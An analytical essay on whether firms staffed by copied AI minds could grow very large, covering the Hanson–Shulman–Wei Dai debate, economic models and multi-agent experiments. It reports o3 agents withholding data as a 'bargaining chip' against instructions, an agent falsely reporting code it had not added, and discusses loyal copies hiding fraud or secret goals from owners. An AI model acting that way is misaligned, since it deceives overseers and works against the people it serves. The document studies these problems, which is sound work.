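In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubted that copies could share values as easily as a small file, which is how he thought Shulman was picturing them. He argued that values may not separate neatly from the rest of a mind. For example, a copy that spends a year negotiating with dishonest suppliers may become more suspicious, which is partly a skill and partly a change in how it treats others. Parts of a large system that adapt to different conditions may therefore develop different values, and finding and correcting the differences could be expensive.

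An organisation can prevent drift by using only short-lived copies of one mind, but it gives up much of the benefit of specialisation. Hanson argued that there may be no easy way to merge what different copies have learned into a single mind. The mind that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best specialist. If copies of one all-rounder work at 80% of the specialists' speed, they produce a fifth less, so the organisation comes out ahead only if shared values save more than that.

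Wei Dai accepted this trade-off for emulations, but thought that copies of an AGI could probably specialise and still share the superorganism's values. If he is right, such a superorganism would escape Hanson's strongest objection to copying. Shulman himself warned that fierce competition could push superorganisms to adopt changes that made their members more productive but also more likely to go insane or change their values.

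Hanson also pointed out that successful groups, in both nature and human organisations, tend to enforce loyalty on a small scale and achieve much less of it on a large one. Firms share values more than nations do. Genetic and cultural evolution have long adapted people to loyal teams, so he suspected that making them more loyal would sacrifice something else, such as mental agility. This history is weaker evidence about software, because no tribe or company could test one member's loyalty and then make a million copies of that member. Hanson later added that copies of one intensively trained worker would coordinate a bit more easily, but he saw no particular reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales.

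Social insects offer a rough comparison, since many colonies consist of close relatives. In 1964 the entomologist Charles Michener compared colonies of bees, wasps and ants, and found that the number of young per female usually fell as colonies grew. In 1996 Robert Jeanne and Erik Nordheim reported the opposite for a tropical wasp, whose larger swarms produced more per member. Where output per member falls, poor coordination may not be the cause, because a large colony may use up the food nearby. Close relatives also don't have identical interests. Honeybee workers, for example, sometimes lay their own eggs, which other workers eat.

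### Contracts instead of loyalty

Even if copies could share values, they might not need to. Hanson argued that property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of Shulman's gains cheaply. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from theft by copies of other people, and Hanson thought applying the same rules among copies of one person would cost little more.

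The engine and car makers could also get the gain from merging through a contract. The engine maker could charge 20 per engine plus a fixed fee, and any fee between 800 and 1,200 would leave both companies better off than before. However, the engine maker has to know how many people want cars, and the car maker can claim that demand is weak to get a lower fee. Wei Dai argues that people with different values often can't just ask each other for private information, whereas copies with the same values can. Contracts are therefore a good substitute for shared values when both sides can see the relevant facts, but a worse one when only one side can.

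The technology that makes copies loyal could also make contracts work better. Shulman imagines two countries, each governed by copies of a different emulation, that sign a treaty but don't trust each other. They could send out joint inspection teams. The inspectors would regularly return to an earlier saved state, so they couldn't take military secrets home. Two companies could use a similar team to check the car maker's sales forecasts. In an earlier post, Dai had also suggested that AGIs with different goals might cooperate by merging those goals.

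All of this would make it cheaper to deal with other firms, which by Coase's reasoning would alone favour smaller firms. Patel cites Coase and concludes that AI firms will probably be much larger because copies can communicate so easily, but he doesn't account for cheaper dealings between firms. He may be right, since copies of the same mind would probably still communicate better than strangers, but easy communication inside the firm isn't enough to show it.

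### Costs that markets bear too

Hanson's most general objection was that people with identical values may still coordinate poorly. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar doubt in the comments on Wei Dai's post. In his experience of large companies, the trouble was that the company's plan was too large and complex for him to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from the company.

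Dai replied that a company with fully aligned staff wouldn't need such a plan. It could use what he says Hanson calls the "divisions" model, in which each division works like a separate company and the chief executive only looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them, such as getting the engine division to charge 20. Dai concluded that coordination costs unrelated to values wouldn't stop a single AGI that controlled all resources from being the most efficient way to organise an economy.

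The reply implies that coordination costs limit a firm's size only if they are higher inside the firm than in the market. Separate companies misunderstand each other too. If a car maker orders "the blue valves" from an outside supplier, the supplier may paint its valves blue, just as the car maker's own plant might. Suppose two companies lose 30 million a year to misunderstandings and late reports in dealing with each other. If they merge and carry on as before, they still lose 30 million, so that loss is no reason to stay apart. If a joint head office then costs 2 million and finds opportunities worth 5 million, the merger is worthwhile.

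The same logic holds in Geanakoplos and Milgrom's model, where any two firms with shared goals can merge without losing anything. Dai's reply is therefore strong. Poor coordination doesn't rule out a giant firm if its smaller rivals coordinate just as poorly.

The reply is less convincing in showing that the giant would drive out its rivals. If the chief executive adds value only on rare occasions, the merged company has only a small advantage over separate ones. In the example it gains 3 million a year, which could easily be less than 1% of the companies' profits. Separate companies could survive against such a rival for a long time, especially if contracts gave them part of the same gain. The more headquarters hopes to gain from its divisions, the more it has to coordinate them, and the more its own delays and misunderstandings matter.

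Antitrust laws would also hinder this growth. Shah pointed out that monopolies may already want to merge but that the law prevents it. Dai thought that countries which kept such laws would fall behind those that put their economies under one AGI. Shah agreed that military competition would create this pressure, but doubted that economic competition alone would, because a less efficient country doesn't disappear as a less efficient company does.

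By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that conflicts of interest cost companies significantly more than their other problems do. Dai remained somewhat uncertain because Hanson had said that many other factors affect coordination. Dai hadn't found a list of these factors from Hanson, and Hanson hadn't answered when he asked.

### Prices and outside tests

The information that markets provide may be one such factor. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners can't gather much of the knowledge an economy depends on, because it consists of local facts that soon change. Prices let people act on these facts without knowing them. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why the price rose.

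This is a more serious problem for a firm that mega-Sundar runs from a single plan than for Dai's separate divisions, which could keep using prices. The divisions could bid against one another for tin, and because they shared the same goals, they would have no reason to hide how much they valued it. In that respect they might do better than rival companies.

But an honest bid can still be mistaken. Patel, drawing on the essayist Gwern Branwen, argues that planning inside a firm can be much more efficient than competition in the short run but needs a slower, unbiased test from outside. In a market economy, profits and losses provide that test. Patel thinks a company that grows too large risks losing touch with the market, though he also thinks better AI may allow much larger firms than today's.

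Shah made the related point to Wei Dai that once the divisions stop competing with other firms, the organisation can no longer learn from which companies succeed and which fail, though he guessed that this loss would be small. Dai answered that each division could keep its own accounts, and headquarters could close any division whose losses exceeded its value to the rest of the company.

Separate accounts work well only while the firm has outside prices to compare them with. Suppose a car company's seat division makes seats for 300 each. If other firms sell similar seats for 250, headquarters can see that the division's costs are too high. If the company has bought every other seat maker, headquarters has to set the division's price itself. At 310 the division shows a profit, and nobody can tell from the accounts that the seats cost too much to make.

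The company could set up two seat divisions and compare them, but it would learn less if copies of the same mind ran both. Suppose each division designs a seat, and the profit from a design has a standard deviation of about 10 million. If the designs are independent, choosing the better one raises expected profit by 5.6 million. If the two minds think so alike that the profits have a correlation of 0.9, choosing the better one adds only 1.8 million. A superorganism could create members who think differently, but it would have to make sure that they still shared its values. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the idea of a single, titanic mind "almost certainly wrong".

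The loss of outside comparisons is a coordination cost that is worse inside the firm, so Dai's reply doesn't answer it. But this cost depends more on the firm's share of its industries than on its size. A company with a million workers can still compare its seats with other companies' if it has plenty of competitors. The cost is therefore a better reason to doubt that one superorganism would be the most efficient way to run a whole economy than to doubt that superorganisms could be much larger than today's firms.

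Dai himself mentioned the Soviet Union as a warning, because many intellectuals once believed on theoretical grounds that central planning would outperform markets. Soviet factory managers hid what their plants could produce, and planners also struggled to use the information they had. Value matching would have solved only the first problem, so the Soviet failure doesn't settle the question.

### Whose values do the copies share?

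Copies that agree perfectly with one another may still not want what the company's owners want. Patel concedes in a footnote that AI could make the conflict between managers and shareholders worse, because the AIs running the firm would know everything about it while the shareholders would still know "roughly nothing".

Disagreement inside a company is one way outsiders find out what is going on. Suppose 100 managers know that the accounts are false, and each has a 2% chance of telling the shareholders. If they decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will tell. If they are copies that all make the same decision, the chance is 2%. Bostrom saw this as one of an AI system's advantages, since it would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to bribe. He also thought perfectly loyal parts would make it easier for the system to pursue secret goals, which shareholders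 would have good reason to see as a danger.

Shulman's methods keep copies faithful to the saved original, whatever the original wants. If the original behaves well in every test but values the organisation's growth above its profits, every copy will do the same, and replacing old copies with fresh ones won't fix the problem. Wei Dai's version avoids this by assuming that the workers are aligned to the chief executive. But that doesn't align the chief executive with the shareholders, and he would have a staff who never refused an order or reported him.

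A superorganism that serves its owners poorly wouldn't necessarily stay small. In Jensen and Meckling's model, the founder's firm stays small because investors expect him to waste their money and so pay less for his shares. A superorganism that already makes large profits may not need new investors. If it earns 10% a year on its capital and reinvests all the profit instead of paying its owners, it doubles in size in about seven years without selling shares, and it could outgrow every other firm.

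Owners who foresaw this might refuse to put everything under copies of one mind. They could have a different AI inspect the accounts, or split their money between companies run by unrelated AIs, each with something to gain by exposing the others. Either measure would bring back some of the monitoring costs and conflicts that the superorganism was supposed to remove.

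## Economic models of firms run by AI

The argument for a giant superorganism starts from copies that share the same values. Formal models of AI in firms more often start from information, with a headquarters that can learn what its branches know and has the capacity to use it. Some imply larger firms and others smaller ones, mainly because they make different assumptions about how AI affects markets. All are theoretical, and their numbers illustrate an argument rather than describe real companies.

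### Who should own the café?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig start from the property rights theory of the firm, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed between 1986 and 1990. In this theory, contracts can't cover everything, so people bargain over their joint earnings after they have done the work. Someone who owns the equipment can threaten to leave with it, so she gets a larger share and has more reason to put in effort beforehand. One of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples is a café chain whose managers can spend time learning what their neighbourhoods like to eat.

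Suppose there are two cafés. An extra hour of this work by one manager adds 120 if everyone cooperates, 60 if she has only headquarters and her own café, and 12 if she runs her café alone. The model divides the earnings by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join. For the manager, the three figures get weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. If she owns her café, as in a franchise, the hour earns her 120/3 + 60/6 + 12/2 = 56.

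If the chain owns both cafés, she has nothing to run on her own, so the last term is zero. But when she and headquarters bargain without the other manager, they now have his café as well as hers. If only he knows what his customers want, his café is useless without him, and she earns 120/3 + 60/6 = 50. If AI has recorded what he knows, headquarters can run the two cafés together without him, and she earns 120/3 + 120/6 = 60.

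| What the manager earns from an extra hour | Chain owns the cafés | Managers own the cafés |
|---|---|---|
| Only the managers have the local knowledge | 50 | 56 |
| Headquarters can own the knowledge too | 60 | 56 |

AI therefore favours central ownership first by making local knowledge transferable. Walmart's head office, in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's example, can use detailed sales data to learn things that only a local shopkeeper once knew. Headquarters also has more reason to invest once it owns cafés that it can run without a particular manager. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge can also move the other way. If AI gives every café owner the chain's expertise in buying and planning, she may no longer need the chain.

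AI improves the information in this model, but the manager still cares about her own income. Even in the best case, she earns 60 from an hour of this work that is worth 120 to the whole business, so she does too little of it. Under value matching, she would count the full 120 no matter who owned the café. AI therefore reduces a coordination cost but leaves much of the agency cost in place, almost the reverse of Wei Dai's company of loyal workers.

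### How much headquarters can handle

Headquarters might own all the local knowledge and still be unable to use it in time. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent this by letting headquarters process only K of its N units. AI raises K, which is its second way of favouring central ownership. They show that central ownership produces more in total than local ownership if the units are alike and

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

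The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which running a unit together with others multiplies the value of extra work. Local autonomy, α, is the value of that work when a manager does it on her own, divided by its value when headquarters helps her. In the café example, λ is 120/60 = 2 and α is 12/60 = 0.2. With two cafés and a headquarters that can process both, the chain should own them because λ is above the required 1.6.

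With 100 cafés and a λ of 2, the condition holds if headquarters can process at least 61 of them. If the chain grows to 1,000 cafés and headquarters can still process only 61, λ must be nearly 20 for the condition to hold. If AI raises that capacity tenfold, to 610, a λ of 2 is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may be better even when the condition fails, for example if headquarters' own investments matter much more than the managers'.

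The model gives less reason for a chain to become enormous than these figures suggest. It assumes that λ is the same whether headquarters coordinates a café with one other or with a thousand, so two chains of 50 cafés, each with a headquarters that can process all 50, would get the same doubling and easily meet the condition. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this assumption is strong and suggest reading λ as a minimum. As it stands, the model better explains why a chain would buy out its franchisees than why it would buy another chain.

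Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe cases in which local control should survive. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to steer itself, and trading programs do better when they run close to the exchange. AI systems that learn from past data can fail in rare cases, where an experienced radiologist may still do better. Nobody can list every situation in advance, so contracts remain incomplete even when the parties are machines, and an AI agent at a distant site may need the right to decide what to do when something unforeseen happens. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, though perhaps not steadily, since local decisions have an advantage in turbulent periods. That agrees with Van Zandt's model, in which faster change lowers the largest possible size of a firm.

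### Limits that apply only to people

Hadfield and Koh consider slow communication and a dislike of work to be specific to humans. Artificial agents can pass information to one another almost instantly, which would lower coordination costs. Designers could in principle also build agents that have no wish to shirk, which would lower agency costs because a firm would not need to monitor them.

AI could also add to economies of scale. Agents produce data as they work, and a firm can use that data to improve them and copy the improvements to all of them. A firm with more agents would gather more data and apply each improvement to more agents, so its cost per unit might keep falling as it grows. This could make firms larger even if AI did not reduce shirking or speed up communication.

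Hadfield and Koh are less confident that the agents would do what the firm wants. A designer can't specify everything an agent should care about, just as an employer can't write a complete contract, and nobody can yet reliably determine an agent's goals by inspecting its neural network. Agents might also find ways to cheat that people can't detect. The firm would then spend less on monitoring staff but have a new agency problem with its AI agents. If it had copied one agent many times, all the copies might make the same mistake at once.

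If AI makes firms cheaper to run, they may grow suddenly rather than gradually. *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age* (Chen, Elliott and Koh, 2023) models firms that own scarce capabilities that may each be useful in several markets. Firms can merge to combine their capabilities, split them between new firms or acquire ones that nobody owns. Chen and colleagues had internet conglomerates in mind, but Hadfield and Koh apply the model to AI. In the model, as AI lowers the cost of organising, the economy changes suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

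The invented firm that stopped at 80 units shows one way such a jump can happen. Suppose the firm has no agency costs, and each unit it adds brings in 10 and costs a fixed amount to coordinate. If that cost is 10.1, the firm adds no units. If it falls to 9.9, every unit is worth adding, and the firm grows without limit. With the original agency cost of 0.05n for the nth unit, the same fall would take the firm from zero units to two. A sudden shift is therefore more likely if AI removes the costs that rise with size. Hadfield and Koh introduce the result by suggesting that AI could greatly reduce "coordination costs", then attribute the shift to lower "organizational costs". They define neither term, so it is unclear whether agency costs would have to fall too.

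### When AI makes markets cheaper too

AI can also help a company find suppliers, negotiate with them and check their work. Klein and Wieczorek accept that AI should reduce the control loss in Williamson's 1967 model and let each manager direct more people, which would favour larger firms. But they argue that in fields where knowledge soon goes out of date, AI lowers the cost of using markets more than the cost of running a firm.

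Suppose a company needs delivery schedules and tax advice, and can produce each itself or buy it from a specialist with 50 clients. The work costs the same either way. Organising each task inside the company costs 0.8 million a year, while dealing with a supplier costs 2 million. Keeping up with changes in the field costs another 0.1 million a year for deliveries and 1 million for tax. A specialist can divide this cost among its clients. AI then cuts some of these costs by three-quarters.

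| Yearly cost in millions | Deliveries inside | Deliveries bought | Tax inside | Tax bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.90 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2.02 |
| AI reduces only the cost of organising inside | 0.30 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 2.02 |
| AI also reduces the cost of dealing with suppliers | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.52 |
| AI reduces the cost of keeping up as well | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

The prediction reverses only if AI makes suppliers cheaper to use. Otherwise, the company keeps both tasks inside, as in the second row. If AI reduces the cost of using suppliers and the cost of organising inside by the same proportion, the company buys its tax advice. It keeps deliveries inside because their rules seldom change. If AI also makes it cheaper to keep up with the tax field, the company brings tax advice back inside.

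Klein and Wieczorek give four reasons why keeping up would remain harder for a large company than for a specialist:

1. General AI models improve faster than any one company can adapt its own tools to them.
2. A specialist can spread the cost of following its field over many clients.
3. A specialist can update its tools without testing them against everything else a large company runs.
4. A client can quickly replace a poor supplier, while office politics and worries about careers protect a poor internal team.

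Only the last of these reasons is mainly an agency problem. Value matching would make it easier to close a poor team but would not reduce the number of tax rules to follow. Dai argued that coordination costs limit a firm only if they are higher inside it than in the market, and this may be true of the cost of keeping up. However, a large company could own the tax specialist and let it sell to the other 49 clients, and the cost would then be no higher than before. The argument therefore supports the claim that companies should produce less for their own use more clearly than the claim that they should own less.

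Buying from many suppliers also has a cost of its own, because somebody has to check that their work fits together. In Klein and Wieczorek's model, checking a task that involves k suppliers costs

bk^γ + dqk²,

where q is the share of suppliers whose work has to agree with the others', and b and d are constants. They assume that γ is below 1, because a company can reuse many of its tests. If b and d are 1 and γ is 0.5, a task with ten independent suppliers costs about 3 to check. If half of the suppliers' work has to agree, it costs about 53. Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect the market to suit research and drafting much better than a bank's central ledger or the control of dangerous machinery.

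They expect industries with stable knowledge, such as logistics, to become more concentrated. In fast-changing fields, they expect a few huge companies to run the systems that connect customers with many small specialists, while medium-sized firms that combine the two roles lose ground. They warn that a connecting company that controlled prices, reputations and access could become a gatekeeper, which might bring centralisation back.

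### Decisions that still need a person

A firm may be able to automate most of its coordination but not all of it. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, assumes that each subordinate takes up a share c of a manager's time, where

c = f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + a).

Here c₀ is the share before AI, a measures how much AI helps with routine coordination, and f is a floor that AI can't reduce. It represents important decisions that a person has to make and can't easily test beforehand. In a newsroom, for example, AI may draft the routine stories, but an editor still has to decide whether to publish a disputed one. A manager can direct at most 1/c people, so the span of control approaches 1/f as AI improves. The table assumes that each subordinate takes a tenth of the manager's time at first.

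| Value of a | Span with no floor | Span with f = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 17 |
| 9 | 100 | 36 |
| 99 | 1,000 | 48 |

With the floor, no manager can direct more than 50 people, but the firm can hire more managers. If each manager directs S people, a hierarchy with 10,000 production workers needs about 10,000/(S − 1) managers, counting every level. That is 1,111 managers when each directs ten people and 204 when each directs 50. Doubling the workforce doubles the number of managers, so the management cost per worker stays the same and doesn't stop the firm from growing. Farach also argues that the floor adds a cost but doesn't limit a firm's size once the firm can add managers.

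Whether the floor is an agency cost depends on why the firm needs a person. It is a coordination cost if the editor judges disputed stories better than an AI does, and an agency cost if the AI judges just as well but the owners don't trust its motives, or they want somebody they can hold responsible. The model doesn't distinguish these reasons, and Farach chose the floor's values for illustration.

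He cites one test that makes a floor plausible. Pan and colleagues asked AI models to choose between possible next steps in software and research projects. The models were right 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21.0% of the time when it emerged after substantial further work. Training one model raised its accuracy on engineering decisions by 17.9 percentage points, so any floor may fall. The test did not measure how much of a human manager's time such decisions take.

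### What has happened to the size of firms

The evidence that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite is mostly about older technology. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to call in extra staff. Walmart connected all its stores to headquarters by satellite, and managers there decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% recently. Across the private sector, the equivalent share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

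These trends fit the model, but larger firms could also have grown through mergers or cheaper imports. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also say the trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang found in 2023 that companies that invest heavily in information technology grow larger, though mainly in sales rather than staff. A company run by AI might take over much of an industry with hardly any employees, so headcount would be a poor measure of its size.

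There is some evidence on AI itself, but it concerns the shape of firms more than their size. Farach cites a study of more than 3,100 American public companies in which Ewens and Giroud found that firms had fewer layers of management after adopting AI. Babina and colleagues found that the share of middle and senior staff fell in firms that invested in AI. Both results are consistent with wider spans of control, which don't by themselves make a firm larger.

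Klein and Wieczorek have not tested their forecast against changes in firm size over time. They point instead to small companies that have done very well, such as the messaging service WhatsApp, which had about 55 employees and more than 450 million users in 2014. WhatsApp shows that a small staff could serve an enormous market even before today's AI. It is a less convincing example of large firms breaking up, because Facebook bought it that year for 19 billion dollars.

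## Experiments with teams of copied AI agents

Shulman and Wei Dai assumed that copies of one mind would work toward a shared aim. Researchers can test a crude version of this assumption by running many copies of the same language model with the same instructions and counting what they produce. The models are much less dependable than the workers Shulman and Dai imagined, but they are closer to a workforce of copies than any human company is.

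### Ten copies and a free favour

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model work for an imaginary company for twenty rounds. The company's data came in 100 pieces, such as a department's budget, and each agent started with a different set. Every agent always had two tasks to finish. Each task needed four pieces of data, most of which colleagues held. A public directory showed who had what. Messages were free, and agents kept a copy of any data they sent. The instructions told every agent to maximise the company's overall revenue and to cooperate. Each finished task brought in $10,000, which the company's records credited to the agent that submitted the task.

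The best policy is to ask for every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A simple program that followed this policy finished 204 tasks, which Yadav and colleagues used as the maximum. None of the eight models they tested finished that many.

They then automated one side of the exchange at a time to find out why. When software sends all the requests, agents don't need to know whom to ask, so a poor result suggests that they are unwilling to help. When software answers every request truthfully, agents can't withhold anything, so a poor result suggests that they are bad at asking for data or submitting their work. The table gives output as a share of the ceiling.

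| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

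OpenAI's o3 did no better when software requested the data, but nearly reached the ceiling when software answered the requests. Its copies could do the work, but they didn't give each other the data they needed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gained more from automated requests than from automated replies, so its copies were mostly willing to help but often failed to ask well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed this problem with asking even more clearly, because automated replies didn't help it at all.

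Withholding data from a colleague is an agency cost if the agent does it to get ahead, and failing to ask the right colleague is a coordination cost. On that reading, agency costs dominated in the company staffed by o3 and coordination costs in those staffed by Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although all three companies had the same rules and instructions.

The private notes that the agents wrote each round also support this reading of o3. About 39% of o3's notes mentioned withholding data, gaining leverage or putting its own tasks first. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of data "will be a great bargaining chip". Yadav and colleagues found no such language in the notes of Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent may write a note to justify a decision it made for other reasons, but o3's notes match what its copies did.

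Identical agents can end up bargaining with each other if each wants to finish its own tasks first, because their different tasks give them different aims. Similarly, identical twins who both want the last slice of cake have the same tastes but disagree about who should eat it. Copies therefore have value matching only if what they want doesn't depend on which copy they are. The o3 agents didn't even gain individually from bargaining, since each finished about three tasks on average, compared with about 20 under full cooperation.

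Yadav and colleagues also tried paying agents a bonus of $1,000 for each piece of data they sent. Output from the o3 team nearly tripled, from 34 tasks to 100, while output from the Claude Sonnet 4 team hardly changed. Agents that already wanted the company to do well would not have needed the bonus. However, the bonus may have worked partly by drawing attention to sharing, as the bonuses in Brandts and Cooper's experiment seemed to do. Telling the o3 agents exactly what to do, without paying them, raised their output by 83%.

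The evidence of unwillingness is weaker for other models. The o3-mini agents reached half of the ceiling when they sent their own requests, but only 17% when software sent them. Unwillingness alone would hardly explain why the agents helped so much more when they sent their own requests, and only 0.1% of their notes mentioned withholding or bargaining. The software asked every holder of a missing piece in every round, and messages per finished task rose from about 4 to 23, so the agents may have lost track of what mattered.

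GPT-5-mini is also hard to classify. Its results with automated requests look like unwillingness, but step-by-step instructions alone doubled its output, which Yadav and colleagues took as a sign that it hadn't known what to do. Their test therefore gives a fairly clear answer for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, but it can't neatly divide every model's losses between agency problems and coordination costs.

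### Two programmers and one program

Agents can also fail together when none of them gains from failure. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks based on twelve open-source libraries. Each agent had to add one feature to the same program, which took about 50 lines of code on average. The two features were compatible but usually required changes to the same parts of the program.

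The agents in a pair worked on separate copies of the program. They could message each other at any time but couldn't see each other's code. Software then merged their work, and the pair succeeded only if the merged program passed the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent added both features alone. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, so a pair had twice as many as a single agent.

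| Model | One agent adds both features | Two agents add one each | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues say that pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, around half as often as one agent. The percentages in the table, which come from their counts of successful tasks, are slightly better for the pairs. In their abstract, they say that success was 30% lower on average, which doesn't match these counts. The five relative falls average 43%, and combining all the models' attempts gives 46%. Their calculation, which adjusts for task difficulty, gives 41%. A loss of two-fifths to a half is therefore a better summary than 30%.

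Messages did not raise the success rate. GPT-5 pairs succeeded 28% of the time whether or not they could communicate, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs succeeded about one percentage point less often when they could. Some agents used up to a fifth of their actions to communicate. Messages helped agents avoid editing the same lines, especially if they shared a plan at the start, but code that merges without conflicts can still fail to work.

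In one task, two agents each had to add an option to the same function in Jinja, a tool for generating web pages. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. One of the options controlled whether the function treated "CA" and "ca" as different. By default it should have treated them as the same, but the second agent reported the opposite, and neither agent noticed the mistake. This resembles the case of the plant that painted its valves blue, except that these agents had discussed the work at length.

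Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained its plan, but the other did not take that plan into account in its own work. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. Poor communication, such as leaving a direct question unanswered, accounted for the other 26%.

Most of these losses look like coordination costs. Each agent was responsible for its own feature, so the pair's goals didn't match perfectly, but neither could gain by spoiling the other's work. Broken promises are harder to classify. In one case, an agent reported adding code that was missing from the merged program. A dishonest employee might make the same false report to avoid work, but a conscientious one might make it after losing track of which changes he had saved.

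The set-up also made coordination unusually hard. An agent working alone could see all of its code, while each agent in a pair had to rely on descriptions of its partner's code. Programmers in a company can usually read each other's changes and test the combined program before they finish. If the agents could have done this, they might have caught the missing code and the wrong default. Some of the loss comes from how the experimenters divided the work, and a firm that employed copies could divide it differently.

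### Guessing what a copy will do

Copies of one mind might not need to communicate much if each could predict what the others would do. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in simple games that give both players the same reward. The shared reward removes any conflict between the players, so these games come closer to value matching than the imaginary company does.

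In one game, a player called Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which it is. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Bob can also refuse to guess, for a reward of 0.5 points. Alice can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees them a total of 5. She can also switch a light on or off without losing any points, but they haven't agreed what the light means. If Bob always guesses after seeing the light, Alice should use it instead of removing the wall only when she thinks there is more than a 75% chance that he will read it correctly.

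Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, switched the light on to mean a cat, but GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took it to mean a dog. Each treated its own reading as the natural one, so the two failed to coordinate. Two copies of Gemini 3 Pro coordinated because both connected the light with the cat.

Hayler and colleagues then told the agents that they were playing with an identical copy. GPT-5.2 did worse, although this information should have helped, since a copy is likely to find the same interpretation of a signal natural. As Alice, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It usually switched the light on no matter which animal it saw, so Bob couldn't tell from the light which animal it was. GPT-5.2 acted as if its copy would understand the signal anyway.

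Newer models gave mixed results. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 did. So a model that is better at other tasks isn't necessarily better at this one.

A company could avoid this problem by telling all its agents what the light means. Hayler and colleagues instead gave the agents a shared text with principles for coordinating in many situations. With the text, agents in this game consistently removed the wall and earned the safe reward of 5. That is half of what they could have earned with an agreed signal, but much better than misunderstanding each other. A company can give the same text to a million copies almost as easily as to two, so this coordination cost need not rise with the size of the organisation, as long as the rules cover the situations the copies meet.

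### More agents on the same job

Yadav and colleagues repeated their experiment with twenty agents instead of ten. The ceiling rose to 400 tasks, so a team with the same output per agent would have finished about twice as many. The Gemini 2.5 Pro team fell from 79% to 73% of the ceiling, and the Claude Sonnet 4 team fell from 65% to 51%. The DeepSeek-R1 team finished no more tasks with twenty agents than with ten. The o3 team stayed roughly level, at 17% of the ceiling with ten agents and 18% with twenty.

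An agency or coordination problem limits a firm's size only if it gets worse as the firm grows. When the team doubled, the clearest agency problem did not get worse, but the Claude Sonnet 4 agents, which had mainly struggled to coordinate, produced less per agent. This is only one doubling, though, and the o3 agents were producing so little that their output had less room to fall. The larger teams also had the same 100 pieces of data spread over twice as many agents, so each agent started with less of the data it needed.

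Khatua and colleagues ran a smaller test on 46 of their programming tasks. The success rate was 68.6% with two agents, 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of this fall would be unavoidable if each extra agent also added a feature that had to work. If each feature worked independently with the same probability, a 68.6% success rate for two features would imply 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, so the agents probably got in each other's way more as the group grew.

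Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with small teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Some teams had a coordinator, some discussed the work as equals, and in others the members worked separately before combining their answers. Each team had about as much computing in total as a single agent, so each member had less. The table shows how the best and worst team structures performed relative to a single agent.

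| Type of work | Success rate of one agent | Best team structure | Worst team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Running computer systems | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

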